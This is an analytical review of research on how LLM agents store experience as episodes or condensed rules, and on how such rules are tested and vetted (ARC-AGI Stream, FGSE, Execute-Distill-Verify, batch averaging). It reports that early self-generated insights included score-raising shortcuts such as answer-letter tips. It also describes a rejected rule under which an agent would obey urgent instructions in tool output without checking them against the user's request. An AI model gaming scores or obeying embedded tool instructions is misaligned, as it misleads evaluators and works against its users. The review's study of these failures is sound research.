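Most of the improvement over the original model comes from self-training. Lasting memory with rules adds 2.8 percentage points in science and 3.8 in programming, and the gains are somewhat larger with a second model, OLMo3-Instruct-7B. The tests are small. Biology has only 50 questions, so its gain of 4.9 points amounts to two or three more correct answers.

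For an agent that keeps its rules as text, the second row matters most. Memory alone raised the fixed model's scores by six points in science and nearly nine in programming. Liu and colleagues say this barely improves the model, but it is enough to justify a longer prompt. They also gave these memories to models of the same family, ranging from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. All of them did better, and five retrieved entries helped more than one. A 4-billion-parameter model with five entries outscored an 8-billion-parameter model with none.

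The fourth row shows that, in science, training with a memory written in advance scored more than nine points lower than training with no lasting memory. Liu and colleagues explain that the model kept changing while the advice stayed the same, so the teacher's guidance became outdated.

They also varied how much abstraction the memory contained. With training, each added level raised the science average, from 74.3% with experience alone to 75.7% with insight and 77.2% with behaviour as well. With fixed weights, the averages were 55.9%, 58.3% and 57.2%, so adding behaviour, the most general level, lowered the average slightly. It lowered the biology score by almost five points. General instructions may work well for repeated training but be less useful in a prompt than advice about the particular question.

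Some of the benefit of the behaviour level may come from outside the 8-billion-parameter model's own experience. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, to write and revise the behaviours, and it could have added knowledge that the weaker model never gained from its attempts.

Many of the early insights were also shortcuts. In the first biology runs, about 39% mentioned answer letters, discussed the attempts themselves, gave general test-taking tips or were too specific to one question. Such advice can raise a score without teaching any biology. After the researchers told the model to write only general scientific knowledge and explicitly banned these kinds of wording, the share fell to about 3%.

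That figure comes from a program that searches for phrases matching the banned categories. It is good evidence that the model obeyed the instruction about wording, but the program would miss a shortcut phrased differently. The instructions also encourage broad rules by asking for principles that help with any similar problem and forbidding references to the question at hand, so a model that follows them too strictly might drop a condition that matters.

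In one of the programming examples, an exception was kept as the rules became more general. The task was to add N⁰ + N¹ + … + Nᴹ and print "inf" if the total exceeded a billion. The usual formula divides by N − 1, so it fails when N is 1. The insight was to treat that case separately, and the behaviour generalized this to checking for such cases before using any formula.

The scoring probably helped, because a program that mishandles N = 1 gets no credit if the tests include it, however many other inputs it handles correctly. By contrast, a returns agent that ignores the exception for opened software is still right 94% of the time. Condensing seems more likely to preserve an exception when ignoring it fails the whole task.

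### An independent test in Minecraft

An agent can score better after practice without having learned anything it can reuse. In Minecraft, where players collect materials and make tools, it may still be carrying an axe from an earlier task. Song and colleagues designed their benchmark to rule this out. After the agent practises on source tasks, the researchers reset the world and empty the agent's inventory, so that only its memory carries over to the target tasks.

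They compared four conditions, with five runs each. In one, the agent had no earlier experience. In another it had practised related tasks, such as making a wooden axe before having to make a wooden shovel. As controls, some agents had practised unrelated tasks, such as collecting cactus, and others had practised the related tasks in reverse order. All three kinds of practice lasted for the same number of steps in the game. This is the average share of target stages that the agents completed:

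| Earlier practice | Wood species | Wooden tools | Stone tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| Related tasks | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Unrelated tasks | 20% | 16% | 2.5% |
| Related tasks in reverse | 50% | 24% | 7.5% |

Related practice never beat having no practice on this measure, and agents that had practised in reverse scored higher on all three sets of tasks. This is odd because every reversed practice run timed out, since an agent can't begin by making an axe if it has no wood. Five runs are too few to conclude that memory did harm. For stone tools, where related practice lowered scores by ten points on average, a 95% interval calculated from the five differences runs from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 3.

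The agents were also poor at the game. Making wooden tools took five stages, and even agents without earlier practice completed fewer than two on average. The shovel was the only stage that differed from practice, but it came last, so most runs ended before the agent reached it. Memory could have helped with the earlier stages, which were the same as in practice. But a separate program controlled the character's movements, and advice about crafting helps little if that program can't reliably cut down a tree.

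Practice also gave the agents little to condense. They completed only 8% to 15% of stages on related tasks, so most of their memories were of failures. The advice they drew from these could cover what had gone wrong, but seldom what worked.

The memory in this experiment was simpler than those in the papers on compact rules. It stored individual episodes, each with one sentence of advice, retrieved up to four at a time, and never merged episodes into a general rule. Song and colleagues also ran their version of ExpeL in Minecraft, but only once on each series of tasks and without the four-way comparison. Their results therefore don't contradict the gains reported for ExpeL, workflows, titled strategies or distilled behaviours.

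When an agent with rules beats one without, as ExpeL beat ReAct and Act, the content of the rules may be the reason, but so may the extra text or the additional computation. Giving a third agent an equally long list of rules from unrelated tasks would help separate these explanations. If the third agent improved just as much, the first would not have needed rules from its own experience to get the benefit.

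## The case for keeping the episodes

Another way to test a rule is to compare it with the episodes it came from. If an agent does just as well by reading the episodes, condensing them only shortens the prompt. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on several kinds of task, and agents usually did at least as well with the episodes, so they would keep the episodes by default and make condensing them optional.

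One argument for keeping the episodes is that people can check the rules against them. A rule is new text that a model generates after reading the record of what happened, so it can sound right and still be wrong. A manager who doubted the rule "Approve returns within 30 days" could find the three refusals of opened software if the program had kept the episodes, but not if it had kept only the rule.

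In a web summary of work with colleagues, Zhang describes the aim as "curated raw evidence", meaning that the agent chooses which episodes to keep and deletes the rest.

### ARC-AGI Stream

Researchers need to know which episodes belong together to tell whether a model has condensed them well. This is hard to know for realistic tasks, so Zhang and colleagues built ARC-AGI Stream, a supply of artificial puzzles modelled on a well-known test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows coloured shapes on a grid before and after some change. The model sees ten of these before-and-after pairs and writes a Python function that makes the same change to a new grid.

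A generator builds each puzzle by combining one of six "families" with one of seven "skills". The family determines which shapes change, such as the largest ones or those inside a hollow frame, and the skill determines what happens to them, such as getting a new colour or a border. Because the researchers know each puzzle's family, they can see when a model merges puzzles that have little in common.

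The agent can retain a puzzle and its solution in its episodic store, delete an entry, or consolidate episodes into a rule. The researchers compared three regimes:

| Regime | What the agent may do | What it has for later puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Forced consolidation | It must consolidate in every round | Rules only |
| Free choice | It can retain, delete or consolidate | Episodes, rules or both |
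| Episodes only | It can retain or delete | Episodes only |

In some experiments the agent learned from its own attempts, while in others the researchers supplied correct solutions, so that a bad rule could not come from a bad episode.

### Losing problems the model could already solve

GPT-5.4 first solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. The researchers then gave it the same puzzles one at a time, with correct solutions, and had it update its rules after each one. After ten rounds, the model tried the puzzles again with its rules in the context window and got only about 54% right.

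The paper is inconsistent about this number. Its abstract says the model fails on 54% of the problems, the main text says accuracy falls to 54%, and a chart gives 52.6%, which is ten puzzles out of 19. The main text's version is more plausible because it is close to the chart and to the 55.8% average from ten repeats of the experiment.

The repetition also suggests that the original run made rewriting look worse than it usually is. For comparison, the model had written rules from all 19 solutions in a single pass. In the original run, it solved 18 puzzles with those rules, and its score was 42 percentage points higher than when it updated the rules after every puzzle. Over ten runs, the single pass averaged 70%, and the difference shrank to 14 points.

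A larger test used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory at least half the time:

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| Rules after one round | 55.1% | 22 |
| Rules after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

The researchers chose these puzzles based on results without memory, which may slightly inflate the score in the first row. But that choice can't explain the drop from 55.1% to 38.5%, because both of those conditions used memory.

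After one round, average accuracy had barely changed, but the model never solved 11 of the puzzles. To average 55.1% overall, it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. Without memory, it had solved every puzzle at least half the time, so its accuracy on those 22 can't have been above 63%. The first set of rules therefore seems to have helped a great deal with most of the puzzles and stopped the model from solving the rest. One would expect this from rules that are right for some families and too broad for others.

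More experience can also make rules worse in a more realistic setting such as WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. The agent scored 0.64 with routines that Agent Workflow Memory drew from 8 examples, but 0.20 with routines from 128 examples, the same as with no memory. Performance with stored episodes, however, held up well as their number grew. One routine encouraged the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying anything, and the pass rate rose when the researchers removed that routine.

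### Episodes against the rules made from them

On ARC-AGI Stream, GPT-5.4 averaged 38.6% without memory, 70.4% when its context window contained solutions to earlier puzzles in ordinary language, and 76.6% when it contained them as program code. Under forced consolidation, accuracy at the end of the stream was between 43% and 59%, depending on how many puzzles the model processed at once.

These puzzles suit stored episodes particularly well. Six families and seven skills allow at most 42 combinations, so a stream of 400 puzzles could cover each one about nine times. The limit on retrieval that Xu and colleagues derived matters little when the store contains an example of nearly every combination.

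The abstract also claims that agents with free choice were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate. The ten-run results don't support this. They cover three batch sizes at three points in the stream, and agents with free choice were more accurate in only three of the nine comparisons.

An experiment that took away the episodes and the rules one at a time gives better evidence. Agents that had managed their own memory kept nearly all of their improvement when they could read only the episodes, but did no better than with no memory when they could read only the rules. Switching consolidation off also worked at least as well as letting agents manage their own memory. The benefit therefore seems to come from the episodes, and letting an agent choose which ones to keep doesn't guarantee that it will keep the right ones.

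Zhang and colleagues also compared logs of episodes with published methods for writing rules. As well as Agent Workflow Memory, they tried ACE (agentic context engineering), which maintains a growing playbook of advice, and Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model keeps revising notes for itself. The tasks came from AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, and ALFWorld, a text version of household chores such as cleaning an object and putting it away. This is the share of tasks completed:

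| Tasks and model | No memory | All logs | Best rule method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 73% | 76% (ACE with correct answers) |
| AppWorld, GPT-5-Mini | 14% | 23% | 19% (Agent Workflow Memory) |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-Mini | 52% | 59% | 57% (ACE with correct answers) |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 66% | 74% (ACE) |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-Mini | 54% | 90% | 85% (ACE with correct answers) |
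| ALFWorld, GPT-5-Mini | 52% | 81% | 60% (ACE) |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 92% | 83% (ACE with correct answers) |

The logs do better than the rules in five of the seven rows, even though the last column shows the best of four rule methods for each row. The rules do better in the other two, both on AppWorld. In one of these, Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse with the logs than with no memory.

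The AppWorld differences may be partly due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with ordinary ACE but 60% when ACE also had the correct answers, and it's hard to see why better information would do that much harm. The ALFWorld result is more reliable because the researchers ran the two GPT models four times. The models averaged 91% and 82% with the logs, compared with 75% and 60% with ordinary ACE.

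The paper labels the logs "summarized", so they were already shorter than the full episodes. The experiment therefore tests the merging of episodes into general rules, and doesn't show that an agent needs every word of the original.

A separate group, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), got similar results in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, which tested three open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (a set of simulated science experiments). The models did better with stored episodes than with stored rules in seven of nine comparisons, and worse by about one point or less in the other two. Storing both was worse than storing only episodes, also in seven of nine comparisons. This counts against keeping everything and letting the model decide what to use.

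They propose keeping the episodes and writing new rules for each task. When a task arrives, the program retrieves similar episodes and checks what worked on comparable tasks. It then either shows the agent the episodes as they are or has a model turn them into a pattern to imitate, a plan, or a warning based on past failures. The agent uses this guidance once, and then the program discards it. This method scored highest of the eight they tested in seven of the nine cases, and they report that it needed the fewest model calls on average among the memory designs.

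At the returns desk, a request about opened software would bring up the three refusals, and a model might write "refuse this return, as in the earlier software cases". That advice has to be right for only one customer, whereas a model writing a lasting rule would have to foresee every later request that might retrieve it.

### Judging by stored instances

In support, Zhang and colleagues cite psychologists who proposed that people generalise in much this way. In *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978), Medin and Schaffer suggest that a person classifies something new by comparing it with remembered instances, without needing a general summary of each category.

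In their theory, the similarity of two cases is the product of one factor for each feature. The factor is 1 if the cases match on that feature and a number between 0 and 1 if they don't. The chance of choosing a category for a new case is the total similarity of that category's instances to the new case, divided by the total similarity of all instances to it.

Suppose that a shop worker judges returns like this. She considers the kind of item, whether the seal is broken and the time since purchase, and each mismatch counts as 0.1. A customer brings in opened software:

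1. It matches the 3 refusals on every feature, so they contribute 3 × 1 = 3.
2. If it matches the 47 approvals only on the time since purchase, they contribute 47 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.47.
3. The chance that she refuses is 3/(3 + 0.47), or 86%.

If similarity were the share of features that match, the approvals would contribute 47 × ⅓ = 15.7 and the chance of a refusal would drop to 16%. Multiplying lets three close matches outweigh 47 distant ones, so the exception still shapes the prediction even though nobody has put it into words. But this depends on how much attention she pays to the features that set software apart. If each mismatch multiplied similarity by 0.5, the chance of a refusal would be only 20%.

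Hintzman's *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (1986) explains how a memory that stores only individual experiences could still produce general knowledge. Each experience leaves its own trace. A reminder activates all the traces at once, each in proportion to the cube of its similarity, so a trace half as similar as a perfect match has an eighth of the effect. The person recalls a blend in which common features reinforce each other. On this account, generalising happens during recall, and the individual traces remain available for a different question later. Wang and colleagues' temporary guidance also generalises at recall, although they arrived at this approach for engineering reasons.

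Both theories are about people. A language model may not give close matches as much weight as Medin and Schaffer's formula does, and a retrieval program may not show the model the closest ones.

### Copying old mistakes

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that agents imitate similar episodes. When a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output too, which the paper calls experience-following. This is also a reason for caution, because if the stored output was wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the mistake. The program may then store the repeated mistake, leaving the agent with two bad examples to follow on the next similar task.

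They studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, another planned the path of a car, and the third identified attacks on a computer network. All of them began with a set of 100 to 180 episodes and differed in which new ones they added:

| New episodes added | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
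|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those that a model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

When the hospital agent stored every new episode, it ended up with more than 2,400 and was less accurate than with its original 100. To test whether copying stored outputs was responsible, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same episodes but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones, and its performance improved immediately. For the agent that stored everything, the gap in performance between using the original outputs and using the corrected ones kept widening as more episodes came in.

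This objection applies to unchecked episodes, and it limits what Zhang and colleagues' results can show. In their clearest experiments every stored solution was correct, but an agent at work often has nobody to check its answers. If it wrongly approves a request involving opened software and nobody reports the mistake, that episode becomes a close match for the next such request.

Condensing the episodes wouldn't remove the danger, since a rule based on a mistaken episode can be mistaken too. Wang and colleagues add that deleting a bad rule may not get rid of it, because a model can derive the rule again from episodes it influenced. Their method doesn't fully prevent this, because temporary guidance also affects what the agent does and therefore what the program stores. If the episodes are kept, though, someone who discovers the mistake can look for the records that contain it.

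### Histories that keep growing

At 2,000 tokens per return, 500 episodes would fill a million-token context window. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit and add that combining lessons from different tasks will ultimately require abstraction.

The researchers checked whether long contexts alone explain their results by filling GPT-5.4's window with irrelevant puzzles. Going from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000 lowered its accuracy from 28.2% to 24.6%, far less than the loss from repeated consolidation. But this comparison starts at 99,000 tokens, and the same model scored 38.6% with no memory in the main experiment. If the two tests are otherwise alike, the first 99,000 tokens lowered accuracy more than the next 690,000 did.

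An agent can instead shrink its store by deleting episodes. Xiong and colleagues removed those that the agent seldom retrieved and those that had led to poor results. The hospital agent's store shrank from 1,012 episodes to 248, and its accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.9%. The driving agent kept roughly a quarter of its episodes, and its score fell by about one point. Both agents had a reliable check on their results. When a less reliable model judged the results, the same method lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.8%.

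Deleting the episodes that the agent rarely retrieves could also bring back the problem that keeping episodes was supposed to solve. The agent needs the three software refusals only when somebody returns software. After a few months without such a return, they would be candidates for deletion, while the 47 nearly interchangeable approvals would have been in regular use. It would be better for this shop to delete most of the approvals and protect the refusals, but a program can't do that by counting retrievals.

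### When the facts change

Suppose the shop can now cancel software licences remotely and begins to accept opened packages. The episodic store still contains three refusals, and they are the closest matches for the next request. An agent that copies them will wrongly refuse the return, though it would have decided correctly with no memory and only the new policy to read.

*TEPA* (2026) tests whether append-only memory, which adds entries and never removes them, can become worse than no memory when an agent's tools change without warning. Its comparisons include simple remedies, such as replacing earlier results with the latest successful one. Under that remedy, an outdated entry remains in effect until the agent succeeds in a new way, and the entry may keep the agent from trying one.

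The order of events also matters. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) considers an agent that has to know who currently has access to a system. If a log shows that Anna received access and then lost it, she is locked out, but she can get in if the two events happened in the opposite order. The paper proves that a memory that selects log lines without regard to their order must fail on some pairs of histories like this, whichever model reads it. Keeping the last event that took effect for each permission always gives the right answer.

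An agent may retrieve the right entry and still not act on it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved entries included the current value in 55 difficult test cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

Overwriting old facts as soon as new ones arrive can hurt performance. *AtomMem* (2026) compared two ways of updating facts taken from long conversations. The first rewrote a stored fact whenever new information about the same thing changed or extended it, which led to 959 rewrites. The second made changes only when the old and new facts contradicted each other, which led to 301. The second did better on every measure in the test, and the first did worse on most measures than making no updates at all.

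Rewriting doesn't always save space. One system examined in *StaleBench* (2026) received 329 statements and finished with 327 entries after making 375 updates. Some entries contained information that wasn't in any of the statements, including a guess that the user was probably interested in cycling.

Even within a single task, an agent that overwrites its notes can lose what it has just learned. *AMBER* (2026) studied web agents that tried an action the website rejected. When agents rewrote their notes at every step, the error message was still in the notes after two steps in only 26% of cases, and after five steps in fewer than 1%. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that only added to their notes.

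*MoM* (2026) proposes taking outdated records out of active use but keeping them as evidence of where the current version came from. If the update turns out to be wrong, the agent can go back to the earlier version. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to conclusions. The agent can revise its inferences, but each one stays linked to the original observations, including images, which consolidation does not change.

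The way the program presents old versions of a fact affects the model's accuracy. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a model answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when it read the history as ordinary prose that included the changes. It answered 72 correctly when a database supplied separate dated versions of each fact, because the database returned outdated values along with current ones. For the returns agent, a note such as "the shop refused opened software until March and has accepted it since" may work better than a list of three old refusals and one new approval. But a model writing that note could leave out the date.

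## The case for testing a rule before keeping it

Trying a new rule on other tasks before relying on it can reveal a missing date or exception. This is a reason to treat a newly written rule as a hypothesis until the agent has tried it on cases the model hadn't seen, including some where the rule should not apply.

Tang and colleagues have developed this idea most fully in a method called Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE). Falsifying a rule means finding a case where it fails, and "self-evolution" is the field's term for agents improving through their own experience.

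### Storing lessons without a test

Their diagnostic study of free-form lessons shows why the choice of test cases matters. The researchers tested each lesson on four groups of tasks:

- the original task, with small variations
- new tasks with the same underlying pattern
- boundary cases
- tasks from the archive that the agent had already solved

Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones on both archived tasks and boundary cases. Tests from the first two groups can't reveal either kind of harm. If a shop tested the rule "Approve returns within 30 days" by replaying the return of a kettle and then trying the return of a toaster, it would pass both times.

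The researchers also simulated an agent that stores one lesson after another. Errors built up, especially when the agent kept only the lessons that had improved its score on the original task, so testing rules with a poorly chosen test can be worse than not testing them.

The researchers could fix some harmful lessons by narrowing them, but they tested the narrower versions on the same cases they had used to find the missing conditions, so some improvement was almost certain.

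### What the gate measures

FGSE has the model write each candidate rule in the four-part format described earlier. One of the paper's examples is about booking flights:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The user asks for a round trip and gives the origin, destination and dates |
| Change in behaviour | Select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching |
| Expected effect | The search includes both dates and the round-trip setting |
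| Verifier | A program that checks the booking database |

While the agent works, a small model or a matching program scores how well the situation fits the rule's precondition, from 0 to 1, and the rule applies if the score is 0.5 or above. A well-worded precondition can still fail if the score is wrong.

The program temporarily adds the rule to the agent's memory and runs the agent on three sets of test tasks, called probes. By default, there are 8 transfer probes, where the rule should help; 16 regression probes, which the agent can already solve; and 16 falsification probes. The falsification probes include cases close to the edge of the rule's precondition, cases just outside it, previously solved tasks, and decoys that look like the original task but need a different response.

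Some probes come from the archive, some are variations on the original episode, and a language model writes others. The program discards any that the verifier can't score reliably.

For each probe *x*, let Δ(*x*) be the agent's score with the rule minus its score without it. Scores run from 0 to 1. The gate uses three statistics:

- *G*, the transfer gain, is the average of Δ over the transfer probes.
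- *F*, the falsification rate, is the share of falsification probes on which the score drops or the expected effect does not occur.
- *D*, the regression damage, is the average drop over the regression probes, counting any improvement as zero.

The agent keeps the rule if *G* ≥ 0.03, *F* ≤ 0.05 and *D* ≤ 0.01. All three conditions must hold, so a large gain on ordinary cases can't make up for failures on boundary cases.

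If *G* is high enough but the rule fails another test, the program may narrow the precondition once. It first checks whether some condition could separate the probes where the rule did harm from those where it was safe. If so, it rewrites the precondition, builds new probes and runs the tests again. If the rule fails a second time, the program rejects it.

In the paper's example of a rule saved by the narrowing pass, a calendar agent had to edit the existing event whenever a user mentioned "reschedule". The rule also applied when the user wanted to cancel an event, add a second one or change only a reminder, and it failed 3 of 16 falsification probes. The new precondition required exactly one matching event and an explicit request to change its time. The rule then failed none of the 16 probes, but its transfer gain fell from 10.4% to 7.6%.

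Under another candidate rule, the agent would follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. The rule helped on several transfer probes but failed 5 of 16 falsification probes. The program rejected it because no narrower condition separated the good cases from the bad ones cleanly enough.

### The returns rule at the gate

Suppose the shop tests the rule "Approve returns within 30 days" with 8 probes of each kind and allows a falsification rate of up to 0.1. A manager marks the right decision for every test request, and the verifier compares the agent's decision with the manager's.

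Without the rule, the agent handles 6 of 8 ordinary returns correctly and wrongly refuses the other 2. With it, the agent gets all 8 right, so *G* is 2/8, or 0.25. The boundary cases are 3 packages of opened software and 5 items that the shop accepts, such as unopened software and a kettle in an opened box. The agent gets all 8 right without the rule, but with it the agent approves the opened software, so *F* is 3/8. The regression probes are 8 ordinary returns from the archive, and the rule doesn't change their results.

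All three failures involve opened software, so the program narrows the condition to "within 30 days, and not opened software". It then tests the new version on 8 new boundary cases:

| Statistic | Limit | Original rule | Narrowed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer gain | At least 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Falsification rate | At most 0.1 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0/8 = 0 |
| Regression damage | At most 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
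| Decision | | Narrow and retest | Keep |

The regression probes missed the problem because they happened to include no software. If the program picks 8 of the shop's 50 episodes at random, it has a 59% chance of missing all three refusals, and if it picks 16, the chance is still 31%. Looking for boundary cases is more reliable than sampling the archive at random.

The narrowed rule no longer causes the agent to approve opened software, but it doesn't require a refusal either, so the agent does whatever it would have done without the rule. Here that was the right decision, though a shop that cares about the refusal would want to store it as a separate rule.

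The expected effect also needs careful wording. If it is "the agent approves the return", a correct refusal counts as a failure, because *F* includes every falsification probe on which the effect is missing. "The decision matches the manager's" avoids this. It also catches a mistake that comparing scores would miss. If the agent already approved returns of opened software before the rule was added, its score wouldn't drop, but its decision would still be wrong.

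After a rule passes the gate with 0 failures in 8 boundary cases, its true failure rate on such cases could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence, by the earlier formula for clean records. If one request in ten resembles these cases, about 3% of all the agent's decisions could be wrong. Bringing the upper bound down to the shop's limit of 10% would take 29 boundary cases with no failures.

FGSE's own settings have the same problem. One failure in 16 falsification probes is 6.25%, which is over the 5% limit, so a rule has to pass all 16. Even then, the upper bound on its failure rate is 17%.

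Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter gate, which compares the limits with confidence bounds instead of observed rates. The guarantee doesn't cover their experiments, which used the observed rates. The stricter gate would need far more probes. With three candidate rules and a 5% chance of error split equally between the three statistics, their formula requires 206 falsification probes without a failure.

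### How well the gate worked

Tang and colleagues tested FGSE on website tasks (WebArena), simulated apps (AppWorld), customer service and several other benchmarks. Many of their comparisons involve methods run on different language models, which makes the methods hard to compare, so this table pairs methods that used the same model. A-Mem keeps linked notes that the agent updates, and contextual experience replay gives the agent material from its earlier tasks. A rule counts as harmful if it lowers the agent's score on tasks held back for checking.

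| Model | Method | WebArena | AppWorld | Harmful rules among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | A-Mem | 14.9% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | FGSE | 38.6% | 74.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | Contextual experience replay | 36.7% | 44.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | FGSE | 39.2% | 76.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | ACE | 26.4% | 68.2% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | FGSE | 39.8% | 78.8% | 3.6% |

With DeepSeek-V3.1, FGSE also completed 72.4% of retail customer-service tasks, compared with 66.5% for ACE. To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time:

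| Version | Harmful rules among those kept | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| Free-form lessons instead of four-part rules | 11.3% | 72.9% |
| No falsification probes | 10.6% | 75.8% |
| A language model's judgement instead of a verifier | 9.4% | 74.1% |
| No transfer probes | 8.2% | 74.9% |
| No regression probes | 8.1% | 76.9% |
| No monitoring after a rule is stored | 6.5% | 77.2% |
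| No narrowing | 4.4% | 75.4% |

The four-part format made the largest difference, which suggests that just having to state a condition helps. Falsification probes cut the share of harmful rules by about two-thirds but raised the AppWorld score by only three points, so a developer who looked only at task scores could easily decide that the probes weren't worth using. Narrowing barely changed the share of harmful rules, but it improved the agent's performance by letting it keep useful rules that it would otherwise have rejected.

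Every version in the second table beat ACE's 68.2% on AppWorld with the same model. Much of the lead over ACE may therefore come from something other than the gate, although the remaining parts could also partly make up for a missing one.

The 3.6% figure is also uncertain, because the paper reports harmful-rule rates for 14 benchmarks and 10 of them are higher. The 14 rates range from 1.9% on school mathematics problems to 13.1% on questions about long conversations, with a simple average of 7.4%. Tang and colleagues don't explain why this average is higher than 3.6%. The ablations are still good evidence that testing reduces harm.

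In one run, the program evaluated 380 candidate rules and kept 104. It rejected another 101 that improved transfer by more than the required amount. These failed 23% of their falsification probes on average, compared with 1.3% for the accepted rules. A gate based only on improvement would have accepted all 101. The 1.3% average would be impossible with 16 probes and a 5% limit, so this run must have used different settings.

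### Review by other models

Running an agent 40 times to check one rule isn't always practical. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, have other models review the rule instead. Their method, Execute-Distill-Verify, has three stages:

1. Two different models each attempt a task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. A third model compares the four attempts and writes candidate lessons, including when each one applies.
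3. The first two models review each lesson separately, and the agent stores it only if both approve.

The reviewers see all four attempts, the feedback from the environment and the task's rules. They can reject a lesson because it is wrong, unsupported, redundant or too general. They don't run the task again to see whether the lesson works.

Zhu and colleagues had people judge a fixed set of candidates, so they could measure what the review kept and discarded. Of every 100 candidates, 80 were correct and 20 were wrong. The two reviewers together kept about 66 of the correct ones and 2 of the wrong ones. Keeping the same number at random would have left about 14 wrong ones in memory.

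Alone, the first reviewer approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the second approved 32%. Both approved the same wrong lesson 12% of the time, close to the roughly 13% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. On these candidates, the second review therefore helped nearly as much as an independent one could. Zhu and colleagues warn that different models may share errors, which would make their agreement less informative on other tasks. They don't report how many lessons people judged, so it's unclear how precise these percentages are.

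In the self-confirmation trap, a stored lesson endorses a mistake the agent made. On retail tasks, this happened with 5% of the lessons from Execute-Distill-Verify, 11% of those from the version of ReasoningBank that compares several attempts, and 22% of those an agent wrote from a single attempt and stored directly.

The method also improved performance on new tasks. Across airline, retail and telecom customer service, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks not used to build its memory, compared with 81.1% with ReasoningBank's multiple-attempt version and 76.4% with no memory. Most of this improvement probably comes from the stages before the review, since adding the review raised the score only from 87.1% to 88.6% on retail tasks the agent had seen before.

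A separate experiment shows why a few bad lessons matter. The researchers chose retail tasks for which the agent had retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong. They then ran the agent 60 times under each of three conditions:

| Memory | Repeated the mistake | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lesson kept | 50% | 40% |
| Wrong lesson removed | 30% | 55% |
| Wrong lesson corrected | 20% | 65% |

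Correcting a lesson worked better than deleting it, which supports narrowing a faulty rule where possible. The researchers selected these cases because they involved a bad lesson, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

At the returns desk, reviewers would have one advantage over probes, because they could compare "Approve returns within 30 days" with the written policy. They could then notice the clause about opened software even if no customer had ever returned any. But if the policy were unwritten and all four attempts involved kettles, reviewers would have no reason to object to the rule.

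### Evidence from many batches

A rule can also look good because of the particular tasks in one batch. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Marginal Advantage Accumulation for Memory-Driven Agent Self-Evolution*, deal with this by collecting evidence about each proposed change over several batches. Their method works from stored episodes and doesn't run the agent again while it is choosing rules:

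1. A model reads a batch of episodes and proposes additions or changes to the memory.
2. If a proposal has the same target as an earlier one and a very similar meaning, the program treats them as the same change.
3. A model estimates, from 0 to 100, how well the agent would do on the batch with the current memory and with each proposed change.
4. The program subtracts the first estimate from the second and adds the result to a running average for that change, in which recent batches count for more.
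5. It applies the highest-ranked changes whose averages are above zero.

Subtracting the estimate for the current memory matters because batches differ in difficulty. Without the subtraction, a poor rule could get a high score because its batch was easy.

One proposed rule for a household agent was to check the microwave before the oven when a task involved heating something. It had estimated gains of 7 and 4 points in the first two batches, but most later estimates were negative. Its average fell below zero, and the program dropped it. Another rule, to move on to the next likely container when an object isn't in the current one, gained 6, 12, 7 and 14 points, and the program stored it.

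Yang and colleagues compared their method with five alternatives on four kinds of task, using four models. It scored highest in 14 of the 16 combinations of task and model. With the strongest Qwen model in the study, it scored 2.3 to 7.1 percentage points higher than a version that judged each batch separately.

It also used fewer tokens while choosing rules. On household tasks it used about 8.5 million, compared with 33.3 million for SkillOpt, which runs the agent again to check its changes. The agent then completed 89.4% of the tasks, compared with 88.1% with SkillOpt. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so the clearer benefit is the lower token use.

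The weak point is the model's estimates, which gave the right direction only 62% to 74% of the time when compared with real runs, depending on the task. Averaging helps if the errors are random. In simulations, three of the four kinds of task needed 7 to 14 batches for the average to have a 90% chance of giving the right direction. However, the program normally drops a change that it hasn't selected after 10 steps, so it may discard some useful changes too early. It can also apply a change after a single good batch, because it sets no minimum number of observations.

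If the estimating model consistently makes the same error, more batches won't correct it. Suppose it always rates generous refunds as good service. It would favour refunding opened software in every batch, and the average would make the error look well supported.

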